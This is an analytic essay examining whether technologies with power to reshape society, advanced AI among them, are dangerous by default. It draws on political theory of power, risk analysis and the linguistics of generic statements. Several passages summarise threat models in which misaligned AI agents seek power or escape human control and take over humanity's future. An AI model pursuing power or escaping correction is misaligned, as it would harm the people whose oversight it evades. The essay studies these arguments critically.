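# Is a technology dangerous by default if it has the power to reshape society? The argument from powerful institutions

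## The argument and who has made it

People who want limits on a government, such as elections and independent courts, usually want them under a leader they admire as well as one they distrust, because a government can change how millions of people live, and most of those people cannot easily leave. Many think the same way about a company that controls a whole market, or an owner who controls most of a country's newspapers and television stations. They worry about how much power the holder has, even when nobody has shown that the holder means harm.

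The argument from powerful institutions extends this thought to artificial intelligence. On this argument, if advanced AI can change how very many people live, including people who never agreed to the change, it is dangerous unless something specific makes it safe. Societies would then have reason to take precautions before anyone explains how the harm would come about. The comparison between state power and digital power is not new. *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) quotes the British barrister Jamie Susskind, who thought that the last century's dominant question was how much of collective life the state should determine, and that this century's is how far powerful digital systems should direct people's lives, and on what terms. His question leaves open whether such systems are dangerous by default, which is the conclusion of the argument from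 institutions.

In this debate, advanced AI means systems that match or exceed skilled people at most intellectual work, including systems that act on their own over long periods. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, pictures it as a country of geniuses. Such a system is misaligned if the goals it pursues differ from those its developers meant to give it. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) illustrates how this could happen with human evolution, which selected people for genetic fitness but left them with goals very different from spreading their genes. Similarly, developers can reward a system on only a finite number of examples, and the system may generalise from them in ways no human would. The control problem is the separate question of whether people could still stop or correct such a system. *Confronting Catastrophic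 Risk* (2025) points out that people often confuse this with misalignment. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of something comparably final, such as a permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future.

### The argument in five steps

The argument has no known canonical statement. The version below is a reconstruction that draws its first premise from how people reason about institutions and its second from writing on AI.

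1. Whatever has the power to reshape society is dangerous by default (the general premise).
2. Advanced AI has, or will have, the power to reshape society (the AI premise).
3. So advanced AI is dangerous by default.
4. What is dangerous by default warrants precautions before anyone shows how the harm would come about (the burden premise).
5. So advanced AI warrants precautions now, and the case for them needs no account of how AI in particular would cause harm.

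Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, and step 5 follows from steps 3 and 4, so a critic has to reject a premise or show that a word changes its meaning along the way. The word "power" may do so. A government gives orders and has interests of its own, while electricity has changed daily life at least as much as most governments have without giving any orders. If the general premise is plausible only for things that make decisions or that somebody directs, then the AI premise has to be true of AI in that same sense. Writers on AI often leave this open. *All Watched Over* (2026) warns that power may by default become concentrated "in the hands of a few entities or the AI itself", although these are quite different holders of power.

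The burden premise is the contentious one in practice. In most disputes over a new product, whoever wants restrictions has to say what will go wrong without them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, which argues for an international duty to regulate AI, comes close to dropping that requirement, because it says much of the risk lies in our inability to predict what the risk is. But it still reduces the many possible harms to a particular one, that people will create something more powerful than themselves and lose control of it.

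A claim of that sort becomes a risk-specific argument once someone gives reasons to expect the harm. The best known concerns power-seeking. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) sets out its three claims: an AI agent with almost any final goal would find power useful for reaching it, developers would struggle to remove this tendency reliably before releasing the agent, and an agent with superhuman abilities that sought power could do catastrophic harm. Each claim is open to dispute, and the paper discusses critics who found that nobody had yet satisfactorily formalized the first in general terms, let alone proved it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds rivalry between states, arguing that the most powerful systems will probably come from states that want more influence abroad, and that the competition for power may then threaten catastrophe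 even if the systems are aligned.

Someone who relies on the five steps does not have to settle any of this. If a theorist refuted the claim about power-seeking, the general premise would be just as plausible. Ngo makes a comparison that seems to support this reasoning. People who worried about nuclear weapons before any existed might have feared deliberate use, accidental use, a chain reaction far larger than anyone anticipated, or political instability. He notes that some reasons that seemed credible then would look silly now, but that the overall concern was reasonable. So people can be right to worry even if they disagree about the mechanism or are wrong about it.

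The comparison with nuclear weapons supports less than it appears to, however. The imagined worriers would have known that the thing was a bomb, even if they were unsure how it would do its damage. They would have known much more about the danger than someone who knows only that something will be powerful. The general premise needs cases in which reach alone, without any knowledge of what the power was for, turned out to be good grounds for alarm. States, monopolies and mass media are supposed to supply those cases.

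### Three strengths of conclusion

People who say that AI is dangerous may mean different things. They may mean that it deserves attention, so people should study it, monitor it and ask whether anything is wrong. They may mean that it deserves precaution, so people should accept the burden of testing, oversight or limits on use now to make harm less likely. Or they may mean that AI will probably cause a catastrophe.

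The essay *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, which tries to use only very robust assumptions, uses an analogy to separate reasons for paying attention to AI from reasons for concern. If astronomers found an object in the solar system whose shape and motion resembled no planet, moon or comet, they would have good reason to study it closely but not yet a reason to fear it. In the five steps, the AI premise by itself is enough to justify attention, given the modest assumption that very large changes are worth watching. A reader can therefore reject the general premise and still accept that AI deserves attention.

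The case for precaution depends on the whole argument, but it doesn't require a forecast of disaster. Voters limit their president's term of office because they think tyranny is a serious enough possibility and the limit a small enough burden, not because they predict that this president or the next will become a tyrant. The same reasoning applies to AI. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* reports that median estimates from groups of AI researchers, forecasters and other specialists often put the chance of "human extinction or similar disempowerment" from AI at around 0.4% to 5%. AI Impacts also warns that most of these groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting, so the figures deserve little weight as measurements. They still illustrate the point, because someone who puts the chance at 2% doesn't expect a catastrophe but would still make considerable sacrifices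 to reduce it to 1%.

The clearest example of the claim that catastrophe is probable is *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. It gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like their current understanding or methods. The institute bases this conclusion on specific claims beyond the technology's power, including that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

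The argument can't support a stronger conclusion, because its general premise applies to everything with the power to reshape society, including every large state, dominant company and national broadcaster. Some of these have done terrible harm, but most have not brought about anything like the end of their societies, let alone of humanity. If "dangerous by default" meant "will probably cause catastrophe", the premise would be false, as countries like Denmark show. The premise must therefore mean something weaker, and the argument can justify attention and at most precaution. The five steps also don't settle how much precaution is justified or what is worth giving up for it.

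### The nearest published statements

Several authors have argued from the size of AI's effects without settling on a mechanism. The earliest discussed here is Garfinkel (2018), who gave the talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* to effective altruists (people who try to work out where their money and effort will do the most good). He set out an intuitive argument that AI is "a big deal". According to this argument, the future matters most, technology will make it very different from the present, and AI stands out among the technologies likely to make especially large changes, so working on AI is a good way to influence the future.

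Garfinkel accepted most of the premises but denied that the conclusion follows, because a change can be enormous without giving anyone much influence over it. An Englishman in 1780 might have foreseen that industry would transform the world, but it is still unclear what he could have done that would have a lasting and foreseeably good effect today.

The argument he criticizes differs from the argument about institutions in both its recommendation and its reasons. It is about where people should work, and somebody could accept all of it and still expect AI to turn out very well, since "very different" is compatible with "much better". The objection about leverage also applies to the argument about institutions, but only to the burden premise, because a precaution that changes nothing has drawbacks and no benefit. The objection doesn't show that a technology is safe, since a thing can be dangerous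 even if nobody can do anything about it.

Ngo named this family of arguments the "argument from large impacts" and placed it last in a list of six reasons to care about AI safety, as the most general of them. He was describing arguments he had encountered and did not necessarily endorse them. In the weak version, advanced AI will be at least as big an economic jump as the industrial revolution and will therefore affect the long-term course of history. In response to the example of the Englishman of 1780, Ngo guessed that AI will develop faster than industry did, so power will be more concentrated during the transition and the outcome will be easier to influence. That may be right, but the concentration of power that gives a well-placed reformer more leverage is also what people fear in states and monopolies.

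AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) set out the weak version in explicit steps. It argues that advanced AI will probably have a large impact relative to other developments, so it is more likely than they are to alter humanity's long-term path. Other things equal, developments with large impacts are more likely to be worth influencing. AI currently looks possible to influence, so it is especially likely to be worth trying to influence. None of these steps mentions harm, although the "x-risk" in the title means existential risk.

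The objections that AI Impacts lists are also useful for the argument about institutions, because most of them question how size is measured. It is unclear what counts as one development, and anything looks big if enough things are grouped together, as they are in the phrase "modern science". It is also unclear whether the impact is large compared with a world without any AI or with a world that never changes, neither of which is likely. And the rule that bigger things deserve more thought works well for dismissing trivial matters, such as choosing a flavour of jam, but badly for ranking AI against, say, the improvement of institutions, when both are vaguely huge and one person can contribute very little to either.

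In the later list of ten arguments, AI Impacts shortened the reasoning to two steps, that AI will have very large impacts relative to the scale of human society and that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. This is the closest published version of steps 1 to 3, and its second step is a more cautious version of the general premise. The second step is plausible, because a wider range of possible outcomes includes worse ones. But it also includes better ones, and that is no reason to think bad outcomes are more likely than good ones. AI Impacts adds that by this reasoning perhaps nobody should leave the house, since minor acts frequently have large effects on the world. A defender of the argument about institutions can answer this fairly easily, because nobody controls the remote consequences of a walk to the shops or can use them as leverage over other people.

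The bluntest version is "Why will AI be dangerous?", a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place. It argues that useful systems must be dangerous because they have large effects. If this is right, a developer cannot simply remove the danger and keep the usefulness. But the argument shows only that such systems can do harm. Governments and monopolists trouble people because someone directs their power and those who live under it have little say, and the argument has no counterpart to this.

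Other arguments do concern who ends up with the power. In the strong version of the argument from large impacts, as Ngo reports it, humans control the world to the extent they do because of their intelligence, so we should expect much more intelligent entities to end up controlling humanity's future unless there are reliable and feasible ways to prevent it. The "unless" gives this the form of a claim about danger by default, but the claim rests on superior intelligence, which is not why citizens distrust a finance ministry. In a note he later added to the post, Ngo counted the strong version as one facet of what he calls the "second species" argument, together with three more specific worries about misaligned AI. That grouping moves it closer to the risk-specific arguments that the reasoning about institutions was meant not to depend on.

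Another item on Ngo's list comes closer to the suspicion of institutions. It holds that no human is safe with absolute power over the very long term, and Ngo doubts that any known institution is much safer. Committees vary less than individuals, but as they grow they run into the familiar problems of democracy, which seems unlikely to keep working over millennia. This argument distrusts power whoever holds it, so it applies even to an AI that faithfully carries out its owner's wishes. But it concerns absolute power over very long periods, a much larger worry than that of voters who want to limit a mayor. Ngo no longer considers it an AI safety problem.

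The closest match is *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, which begins from institutions. Finance, justice and government are powerful systems, meaning that small changes to their design can have much larger effects on the future of life. All such systems so far need people as parts; a court could not issue a summons if nobody came to work. AI may produce the first powerful systems that do not need people. Engineers can modify every part of these systems, which they cannot do with human minds, so the systems should improve steadily. As a result, the humans who deploy them will gain power fast, at least for a time. Existential risk has risen with human power over the past few millennia, so rapid gains in power should worry us by default, whether or not humans later lose control to the machines.

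This reasoning needs no claim about what AI systems will want. Like the five steps, it treats power as the reason for concern, but it differs from them in two ways. The essay uses courts and treasuries as examples of power without claiming that they are dangerous. It also places the danger in how quickly people gain power, whereas the general premise would apply equally to a power that had not grown for a century. The historical evidence is also thinner than a trend over millennia suggests. Humans had hardly any means of destroying themselves until the twentieth century, so the line is nearly flat for most of its length and then jumps, and a single jump is weak support for a general law. The essay also grants that rapid gains in power have sometimes reduced existential risk.

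Many arguments reach the same conclusion, which Garfinkel and Ngo both see partly as a warning. People who keep a conclusion while their reasons for it change may be reasoning towards what they already believe. Garfinkel calls this "justification drift" and said that it had to some extent happened to him. An argument that names no mechanism is especially vulnerable to this problem, because the failure of any particular prediction about AI doesn't count against it. It is only as strong as its general premise, and the evidence for that premise has to come from things other than AI.

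Institutions can also be used to argue the other side. One objection AI Impacts lists to the argument that competent, misaligned agents will take control is that the argument appears to apply to corporations too, so its defenders need to explain why corporations are not an existential risk. Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, considers states and large corporations the best analogues for highly capable AI and takes some encouragement from them, because people have kept them working mostly for human benefit. But he observes that people have so far managed this only by setting one powerful body against another, as when the EU legislates against social media companies. If so, the good record of institutions is partly the result of precautions, and it is not evidence of how they would have behaved without any.

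## What it means to have the power to reshape society

Comparing AI with states and corporations, as Bowkis does, is informative only if they all have power in the same sense. The power to reshape society is the capacity to change how very many people live. Nobody has to choose what the change will be, so both a parliament and a ten-year drought can have this power.

### Power to and power over

Political theorists use the word "power" both for an ability and for a relation between people. Thomas Hobbes meant an ability when he defined a person's power as their present means of getting some future good, and Hanna Pitkin pointed out that the word is related to the Latin *potere*, to be able. Max Weber meant a relation when he defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance. Robert Dahl similarly held that A has power over B to the extent that A can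 get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), which surveys these definitions, calls the ability "power-to" and the relation "power-over".

The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Automatic Authorities* (2024), applies the distinction to AI and focuses on "power over". Suppose Alice wants Bob to hand over his employer's secrets. She could break his arm, which directly makes his life worse. She could threaten to break it, which removes his option of staying silent unharmed. Or she could show him evidence that disclosure would benefit the public, which changes what he believes and wants. Lazar counts all three as exercises of power, even honest persuasion, so having power over people doesn't prove ill will.

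He treats "power to" mainly as a question of fair distribution. It is good if people can do more harmless things, and the remaining questions are who gets the new abilities and whether harmful ones come with them. "Power over" also raises the worry about domination, which means being subject to someone who could interfere at will, even if they never do.

Theorists disagree about whether "power to" and "power over" are two concepts. Pamela Pansardi, in *Power to and power over* (2012), argued that both expressions describe the same social facts, because a person's power to do things also consists in relations with others. Peter Morriss defended the distinction in reply, and *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017) found their exchange inconclusive. The argument from institutions doesn't require settling this debate, but anyone who uses it has to notice when an ability becomes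 power over other people. If a company's AI designs medicines faster than its competitors can, the company has gained an ability, and it gains power over patients once they depend on its medicines and have no alternative. Evidence that AI lets people do much more therefore doesn't by itself show that it gives anyone the kind of power that makes people wary of governments and monopolies.

Lazar measures power over people in three ways. Its degree is how strongly the holder can affect someone, its scope is how much of that person's life the holder can affect, and its concentration depends on how many people are subject to the same holder. In this argument, reach combines the number of people affected with the share of their lives affected. It can be large even if the effect on each person is slight. Lazar imagines an evenly divided electorate and someone who can shift each voter's choice by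 a fraction of a per cent. That person has hardly any power over a particular voter but may well decide the election.

### Deciding and carrying out

A government can be powerful because its rulers can decide whatever they like or because its officials can carry out decisions. The sociologist Michael Mann, in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984), called these despotic and infrastructural power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to penetrate society and carry out its decisions across its territory. Mann compares the despot to the Red Queen, who can have anyone at hand executed on a whim, while subjects out of her sight are fairly safe. Modern democratic leaders lack that power, but their states can tax people's income at source, which according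 to Mann no state could do before about 1850.

A state can have much or little despotic power and much or little infrastructural power, which gives Mann four types. Medieval feudal states had little of either. Emperors in Rome or Assyria faced few limits on what they could decide, but they could carry out little in the provinces without help from other powerful groups. Capitalist democracies, which Mann calls bureaucratic states, have constrained leaders and very effective administrations. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came close to combining both powers, although Mann thinks they probably gave up some infrastructural power for the sake of despotic power. Neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

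Mann found that, over the long run, infrastructural power has grown enormously while despotic power has risen and fallen without any trend. This is a problem for the general premise. If infrastructural power by itself made a state dangerous, modern Denmark would be more dangerous to its inhabitants than the Assyrian empire was to its subjects, since the Danish state affects far more of its people's daily lives.

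A defender of the premise can reply that whoever takes over the state can still use the machinery, and Mann gives this some support. If a modern state had a Red Queen, he writes, nobody would have anywhere to hide. He also expects states with more infrastructural power to make more binding rules, and so to be more likely to treat individuals and marginal groups despotically. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) adds that infrastructural power can come to serve despotic ends, especially in wartime, though it also describes that power as reciprocal. This is a good reply, but it makes the danger depend on who might come to direct the machinery as well as on how far it extends.

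### Reach, control and intention

Control is the ability to choose what effects something will have, and a person or thing can affect a great deal without it. Abizadeh (2025) gives an example in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*. A man takes out his wallet to give alms, and a thief notices and robs him. The man helped to cause the robbery, but he did not exercise power to bring it about. Abizadeh distinguishes the power of any entity to cause changes from the power of an agent, which at its core is the capacity to obtain what one might want. He tests whether someone has an agent's power over an outcome by asking whether it would happen if they favoured it.

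People can have the power to bring about an outcome without favouring it. John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, but he still had it, because he could have got his way if he had wanted to. Powerful people may not even have to act. Abizadeh describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out without a word from him. So a person can influence others, and have power over them, without intending to affect them.

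Bertrand Russell's well-known definition of power as "the production of intended effects", from the 1938 chapter *The Forms of Power*, is too narrow for this argument. It leaves out the side effects of large organisations and technologies, which are a good part of what worries people. Russell also saw that power can be hard to compare, which affects any claim about how much power AI has. If two artists both want to paint well and get rich, and one only paints well while the other only gets rich, there is no way to say which has more power. We can say that someone who achieves many of their aims has more power than someone who achieves few, but a comparison between an AI system and a finance ministry may have no exact answer.

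Theorists disagree about whether effects that nobody directs count as power. In *Nobody to shoot*, Hayward and Lukes (2012) debate cases where people seem subject to power although no identifiable actor is responsible for what constrains them. Hayward would describe these cases as power and domination, while Lukes thinks those words imply an agent. Lazar also reserves "power" for agents, because other concepts can describe how social structures affect people's prospects. The argument from institutions can use either sense, provided its defenders use it consistently. In the broad sense, the general premise covers droughts as well as parliaments, while in the narrow sense it covers only powers that have a holder, meaning a person, organisation or system whose decisions direct them.

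### Five cases

| Case | Does it have reach? | Does it have a will? | Who could stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank | Yes, over nearly everyone who uses the currency | Yes, that of the officials who set its policy | The legislature, by changing the law |
| Dominant search engine | Yes, over what a large share of the world's people find out | The company has one; the ranking software is a harder case | Executives quickly, courts and regulators slowly, users by leaving |
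| Best-selling novelist | Yes, though the effect on most readers is slight | Yes | A publisher beforehand; afterwards mostly the readers, one at a time |
| Electricity grid | Yes, over almost everything people do in a rich country | No, but its operators do | The operators, though society could not bear it for long |
| Pandemic virus | Yes, potentially over most of humanity | No, and nobody directs it | No single person; many people acting together can slow it |

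A central bank has something like despotic power within a narrow field. It doesn't negotiate with borrowers before it raises interest rates, and commercial banks pass its decision on to them. But its control is imprecise. It can make loans more expensive for everyone, and a builder may go bankrupt as a result, but it could not use the interest rate to ruin that builder and spare his competitors.

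A search company can be much more selective. If it moves a shop's website from the first page of results to the tenth, the shop may lose most of its customers to rivals. Usually nobody at the company has heard of the shop, but by Abizadeh's test the company still has power over it, because the shop would disappear from view if the company wanted it to. Many website owners also write their pages to suit what they think the ranking rewards, much as the henchmen anticipate the godfather's wishes. Lazar argues that a search company cannot avoid exercising power, because it has to put some results above others and people disagree deeply about which information matters. Its scope is still narrower than a state's. Mann says General Motors rules the assembly of cars and some of the life-chances of its workers, shareholders and customers, but not the territory around Detroit. A search company likewise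 controls a function rather than a territory, though people use that function in many countries.

The example of the novelist shows that having intentions may add little to having a wide reach. She chooses every word, but she can't control how millions of readers interpret them. If she wanted her readers to change their religion, very few would. She may have a slight influence on each reader that adds up, as in Lazar's example of the election, but she has little ability to direct it.

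Cutting off electricity is much easier than reversing the changes it has made to society. A grid's operators can cut off a district in minutes, which gives them, or a government that commands them, power over the people who live there. But no operator decided that night shifts, refrigerators and tall buildings with lifts would become ordinary, and a country that regretted these changes could hardly reverse them by turning off the supply.

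A virus shows that something can be extremely dangerous without having a will. But it is weak evidence that anything with the power to reshape society is dangerous by default, because a pandemic virus changes people's lives largely by making them ill or afraid of illness. Doctors have reason to fear it because they know what it does to the body, which is an argument from a specific risk rather than from its power over society.

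States, monopolies and media companies, like the central bank and the search company, have both great reach and people directing them. We therefore can't tell from their record alone whether reach is enough to make something dangerous, or whether it must also be in the hands of someone with interests of their own. A technology may have reach without having interests, as electricity does. The difference also affects which precautions make sense. Elections, courts and term limits work on officials who can be persuaded, threatened or replaced, but they would not stop a virus.

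### Three things "the power of AI" can mean

People who speak of AI's power may mean the power of the system itself, as an actor. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that policymakers are wrong to treat AI as one more product, platform or kind of infrastructure, and they would count some advanced systems as actors in society, alongside states, companies and the public. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues instead that AI systems get their purposes from outside, that any randomness in their behaviour comes from their developers' choices, and that operators correct them when they fail, as people do with tools. On this view, talk of AI agency distracts from the companies and authorities that are responsible.

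The point about outside purposes is weak, because a civil servant also gets her purposes from outside and still has power over the people whose claims she decides. The point about correction is better, because it concerns control. By Lazar's rough test, a system very likely has power over people if it can affect them substantially, could do otherwise and is not under some other agent's effective control. It need not be conscious or morally responsible. He thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already exercise power over their users. They may not meet the control condition, since their developers can retrain or withdraw them, although no employee could check every answer before a user reads it. *AI Narrative Breakdown* limits its claim to the time before artificial general intelligence, so it leaves open whether advanced AI could have power.

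A second meaning is the power that AI gives to the people who own or run it. Lazar calls AI systems used as tools in this way force multipliers. One of his examples is COMPAS, Northpointe's program for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The company's chief executive can affect thousands of cases in several American jurisdictions by choosing one definition of fairness over another. Previously, nobody could do this outside the proper legislative and judicial processes. The power doesn't always go to the person nominally in charge. Human subordinates often fail to do what their superiors have the formal right to command. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that AI agents don't have this tendency, but that the gap between formal authority and real control remains. Much of the real control moves to whoever designs and configures the agents.

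An owner's advantage may not last. Mann points out that writing began in the temple storehouses of Mesopotamian city-states and at first strengthened despotic rulers. Traders, village priests and small trading peoples later took it up and came to rival the empires. Techniques have also spread from companies to states, as when the Soviet state adopted surveillance and accounting methods like those of Western companies. How much power AI gives its owners therefore depends partly on how soon other people can get it.

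This second meaning is easy to overlook in discussions of AI safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and it defines misuse as harm that a user intentionally causes against the developer's intent. A developer that used its own obedient system to take over a market or a country would not be misusing it under this definition, and the system would not be misaligned either.

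The third meaning is the combined effect of everybody using AI. This is closest to the view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In a summary from the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they describe AI as a "normal" technology, akin to electricity rather than a separate species, without denying that its impact may be large. (Some critics would object that AI is too loose a bundle of technologies to have one impact.) Suppose most job applicants use AI to write their applications and most employers use it to sort them. Hiring could change for everyone, including people who never use AI, although no applicant or employer chose the result. If the change were harmful, it would be what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls a structural risk, a harm that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. As with the virus, many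 people would have to act together to stop it.

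## What "dangerous by default" means

The five-step argument requires advanced AI to be dangerous by default, whichever kind of power it turns out to have. Both parts of that phrase are ambiguous. "Dangerous" can mean that something could hurt someone or that it probably will. "By default" can refer to what happens without safeguards, what usually happens, or who has the burden of proof.

### Hazard, risk and harm

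The classification of processed meat, such as ham and hot dogs, shows why the word "dangerous" needs care. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) puts processed meat in Group 1, the category for things that cause cancer in humans, along with tobacco smoke. IARC (2018) explains that the groups are based on the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not on how likely cancer is at a particular level of exposure, so sharing a group doesn't mean that ham is about as dangerous as cigarettes. Red meat, such as beef, is one group lower, in 2A, which according to WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* means that the evidence is not definitive, so the lower group doesn't show that beef is less harmful than ham.

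Processed meat is a hazard because it can cause cancer, which is the harm. The risk depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Each 50 grams eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%, according to UICC's *IARC Monographs evaluate consumption red meat and processed meat*. If, for illustration, five people in a hundred would otherwise get the disease, about six would get it after adding 50 grams a day. UICC quotes Kurt Straif of IARC as saying that the risk to an individual remains small but that the effect matters for public health because so many people eat processed meat.

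Reach also matters when analysts calculate risk. Specialists have never agreed on one definition or measure of risk, so the *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) gives several. One measure multiplies the probability that a hazard occurs, the probability that someone is exposed if it does, and the expected damage if both happen. Great reach makes exposure more likely. People can avoid sharks by staying out of the sea, but hardly anyone can avoid their own government. We can't tell from reach alone how likely the government is to do something harmful, or how badly it would hurt each person.

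If "dangerous" in the general premise means only that something is a hazard, the premise is true but uninformative, because anything that can change the lives of very many people can make them worse. Staircases and aspirin are hazards too, and nobody concludes from this alone that they need special precautions. The argument therefore needs a claim about risk. Aven and colleagues define "safe" as without unacceptable risk, so calling a technology unsafe also means judging how much risk people should accept.

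### Three readings of "by default"

On the no-safeguards reading, something is dangerous by default if it will do harm unless someone adds safeguards. A nuclear reactor is an example, because its core will overheat if nothing carries the heat away. Supporting such a claim requires knowing how the thing behaves without safeguards, either from cases where they were missing or from an understanding of how it works. The record of reactors with working cooling pumps is therefore no evidence against the claim that reactors are dangerous by default in this sense. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's conditional forecast of extinction is a claim of this kind.

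The meaning of "without safeguards" is often unclear. No state is completely unchecked, because even a dictator needs soldiers to obey and farmers to plant. An AI company would probably do some testing even if no law required it, since customers dislike products that fail. So "harm will follow if nobody does anything" and "harm will follow if people do only what they would have done anyway" are different claims, and the second is more alarming and harder to establish.

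On the majority reading, something is dangerous by default if most things of its kind do harm. Whether most do depends on what counts as harm. Nearly every government has imprisoned an innocent person, so nearly all governments are harmful by that standard, but only a minority are if only mass killing counts. For AI, the answer also depends on what kind of thing we compare it to. Most technologies have not harmed people on balance, but someone who classes advanced AI with empires will get a different answer from someone who classes it with washing machines.

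On the presumption reading, people should treat something as dangerous until somebody shows that it isn't. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) give an example from mushroom picking in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*. In the genus *Lepiota*, the mushrooms that grow large are safe to eat and the toxic ones stay small. Foragers therefore leave all the small ones alone, including young edible ones. This rule is sensible even if most of the small mushrooms in a particular wood are harmless, because a poisoning is much worse than a missed meal. Whether a presumption is sensible depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be and how hard it is to tell harmful cases from harmless ones. For AI, the mistakes include forgoing real benefits while waiting for proof of safety.

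An argument fails if it uses evidence for one of these claims to support another. Suppose someone argues that kings without parliaments or independent courts did terrible things, so power is dangerous by default, and therefore anyone who builds a very powerful AI system must first prove that it is safe. The history of kings is evidence about power without safeguards, but the conclusion is about who has the burden of proof. The argument could fill this gap by adding that AI developers face few effective checks, that outsiders can't easily identify the harmful systems, and that waiting would do less damage than a mistake. These claims about AI may all be true, but the history of kings doesn't establish them.

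If the general premise of the five-step argument is a claim about most powerful things, it is false for any serious kind of harm, for the reason Denmark illustrates. If it is a presumption, the burden premise becomes almost trivial, because presuming that something is dangerous already means taking precautions before anyone has proved harm. The argument then depends entirely on the general premise, and a list of harmful institutions can't support that premise without some account of what would be lost by wrongly distrusting the harmless ones.

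History supports the argument best under the no-safeguards reading, but that reading makes the burden premise harder to defend. If something would do harm without safeguards, people have reason to adopt some, but they need an idea of how the harm would arise to choose the right ones. Engineers install cooling pumps because they know that reactors overheat. Someone who knew only that reactors were dangerous might have built a higher fence, which would not prevent overheating.

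### Why people accept "sharks attack bathers"

"Powerful institutions are dangerous" is what linguists call a generic sentence, one that generalises about a kind without a word such as "all", "most" or "some". Whether people accept such a sentence depends only loosely on how many members of the kind fit it. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about 1% of ticks do, and they reject "humans are right-handed" although more than 90% are. So people can agree that powerful institutions are dangerous without having a view on how many of them do harm.

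"Sharks attack bathers" is a standard example. People accept it even though almost no sharks ever bite anyone. There were 65 unprovoked shark bites and nine deaths worldwide in 2025, against ten-year averages of 72 and six, according to the University of Florida's *Global shark bites return to average in 2025* (2026). The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argues that people accept the sentence because they need much less evidence to generalise about something dangerous. This is useful, because a swimmer could be killed while gathering more evidence about sharks.

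A few alarming cases aren't always enough to support a generalization. Jennifer Saul, who discusses Leslie's account, points out that people wouldn't accept "office chairs explode" after hearing that a few had. According to Leslie, belonging to the kind must be a good predictor of having the dangerous property. On her view, "sharks attack bathers" is true only if the sharks that never hurt anyone "would typically do so given half a chance". An exploding chair presumably has a fault that other chairs lack. *Generalizing About Striking Properties* similarly describes Leslie's view as a claim about dispositions. On this reading, something in the nature of mosquitoes disposes them to carry the West Nile virus, even though most don't.

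For institutions, this account comes close to the no-safeguards reading. "Powerful institutions are dangerous" would be true if those that have done no great harm would typically do it if nothing stopped them. Neither Denmark's good record nor a list of other states' crimes would settle whether it is true.

The sentence about sharks may fail Leslie's test. Great whites, tiger sharks and bull sharks account for most serious attacks, according to KFI AM 640's *California's Deadly Distinction in U.S. Shark Attack Statistics* (2026). If most other species would leave a bather alone even when they had the chance to attack, the generalisation is about the wrong kind, and people should fear those three species instead of sharks in general. The same could be true of powerful institutions if governments that nobody can remove from office do most of the harm that gives such institutions their reputation.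 A clean record doesn't prove that something is harmless, though. KFI AM 640 also reports that a dusky shark killed a diver in South Africa in 2025, the first confirmed fatal attack by that species.

People's readiness to accept such sentences is therefore poor evidence that they are true. Saul repeats Leslie's example that one dramatic act of terrorism by a Muslim might lead people to accept "Muslims are terrorists". According to Mirabile and colleagues, the philosopher Sterken holds that generics about rare properties are false and that people accept them by mistake.

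Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010), in *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications*, asked people about invented animals. Participants would accept "lorches have purple feathers" when as few as 10% or 30% of lorches had them, but when they were given the sentence first, they took it to mean that nearly all lorches did. They accepted such sentences even more readily when the sentences described something dangerous. If people reason about institutions in this way, a few tyrannies could convince them that powerful institutions are dangerous. They might then expect almost any new power to do harm, without noticing that they had moved from a few cases to the majority reading.

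Danger makes people more likely to accept a generalization, but the effect is smaller than philosophers and linguists had supposed. Mirabile and colleagues asked 321 people whether sentences about invented animals were true. Making the property dangerous increased acceptance about as much as making it almost ten percentage points more common. They also asked 199 people about the standard examples. Everyone accepted "birds fly" and "dogs bark", but acceptance of the sentences about rare dangers, including the one about sharks, ranged from 47% to 96%.

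It is less clear that claims about institutions work like claims about sharks. In *Differences in the evaluation of generic statements about human and non-human categories*, Tasimi, Gelman and colleagues told 400 adults what percentage of "krens" were dangerous or wonderful, then asked them to rate the truth of the matching generic sentence from 1 to 7. When krens were tools, "krens are dangerous" averaged 4.69 and "krens are wonderful" 3.86. When krens were people, the averages were 4.29 and 4.07, which was not a statistically significant difference. The researchers suggest this is because people tend to think other people are good deep down. A later experiment with 800 adults found a bias towards danger for things but no significant bias for people, although the difference between things and people was not itself significant.

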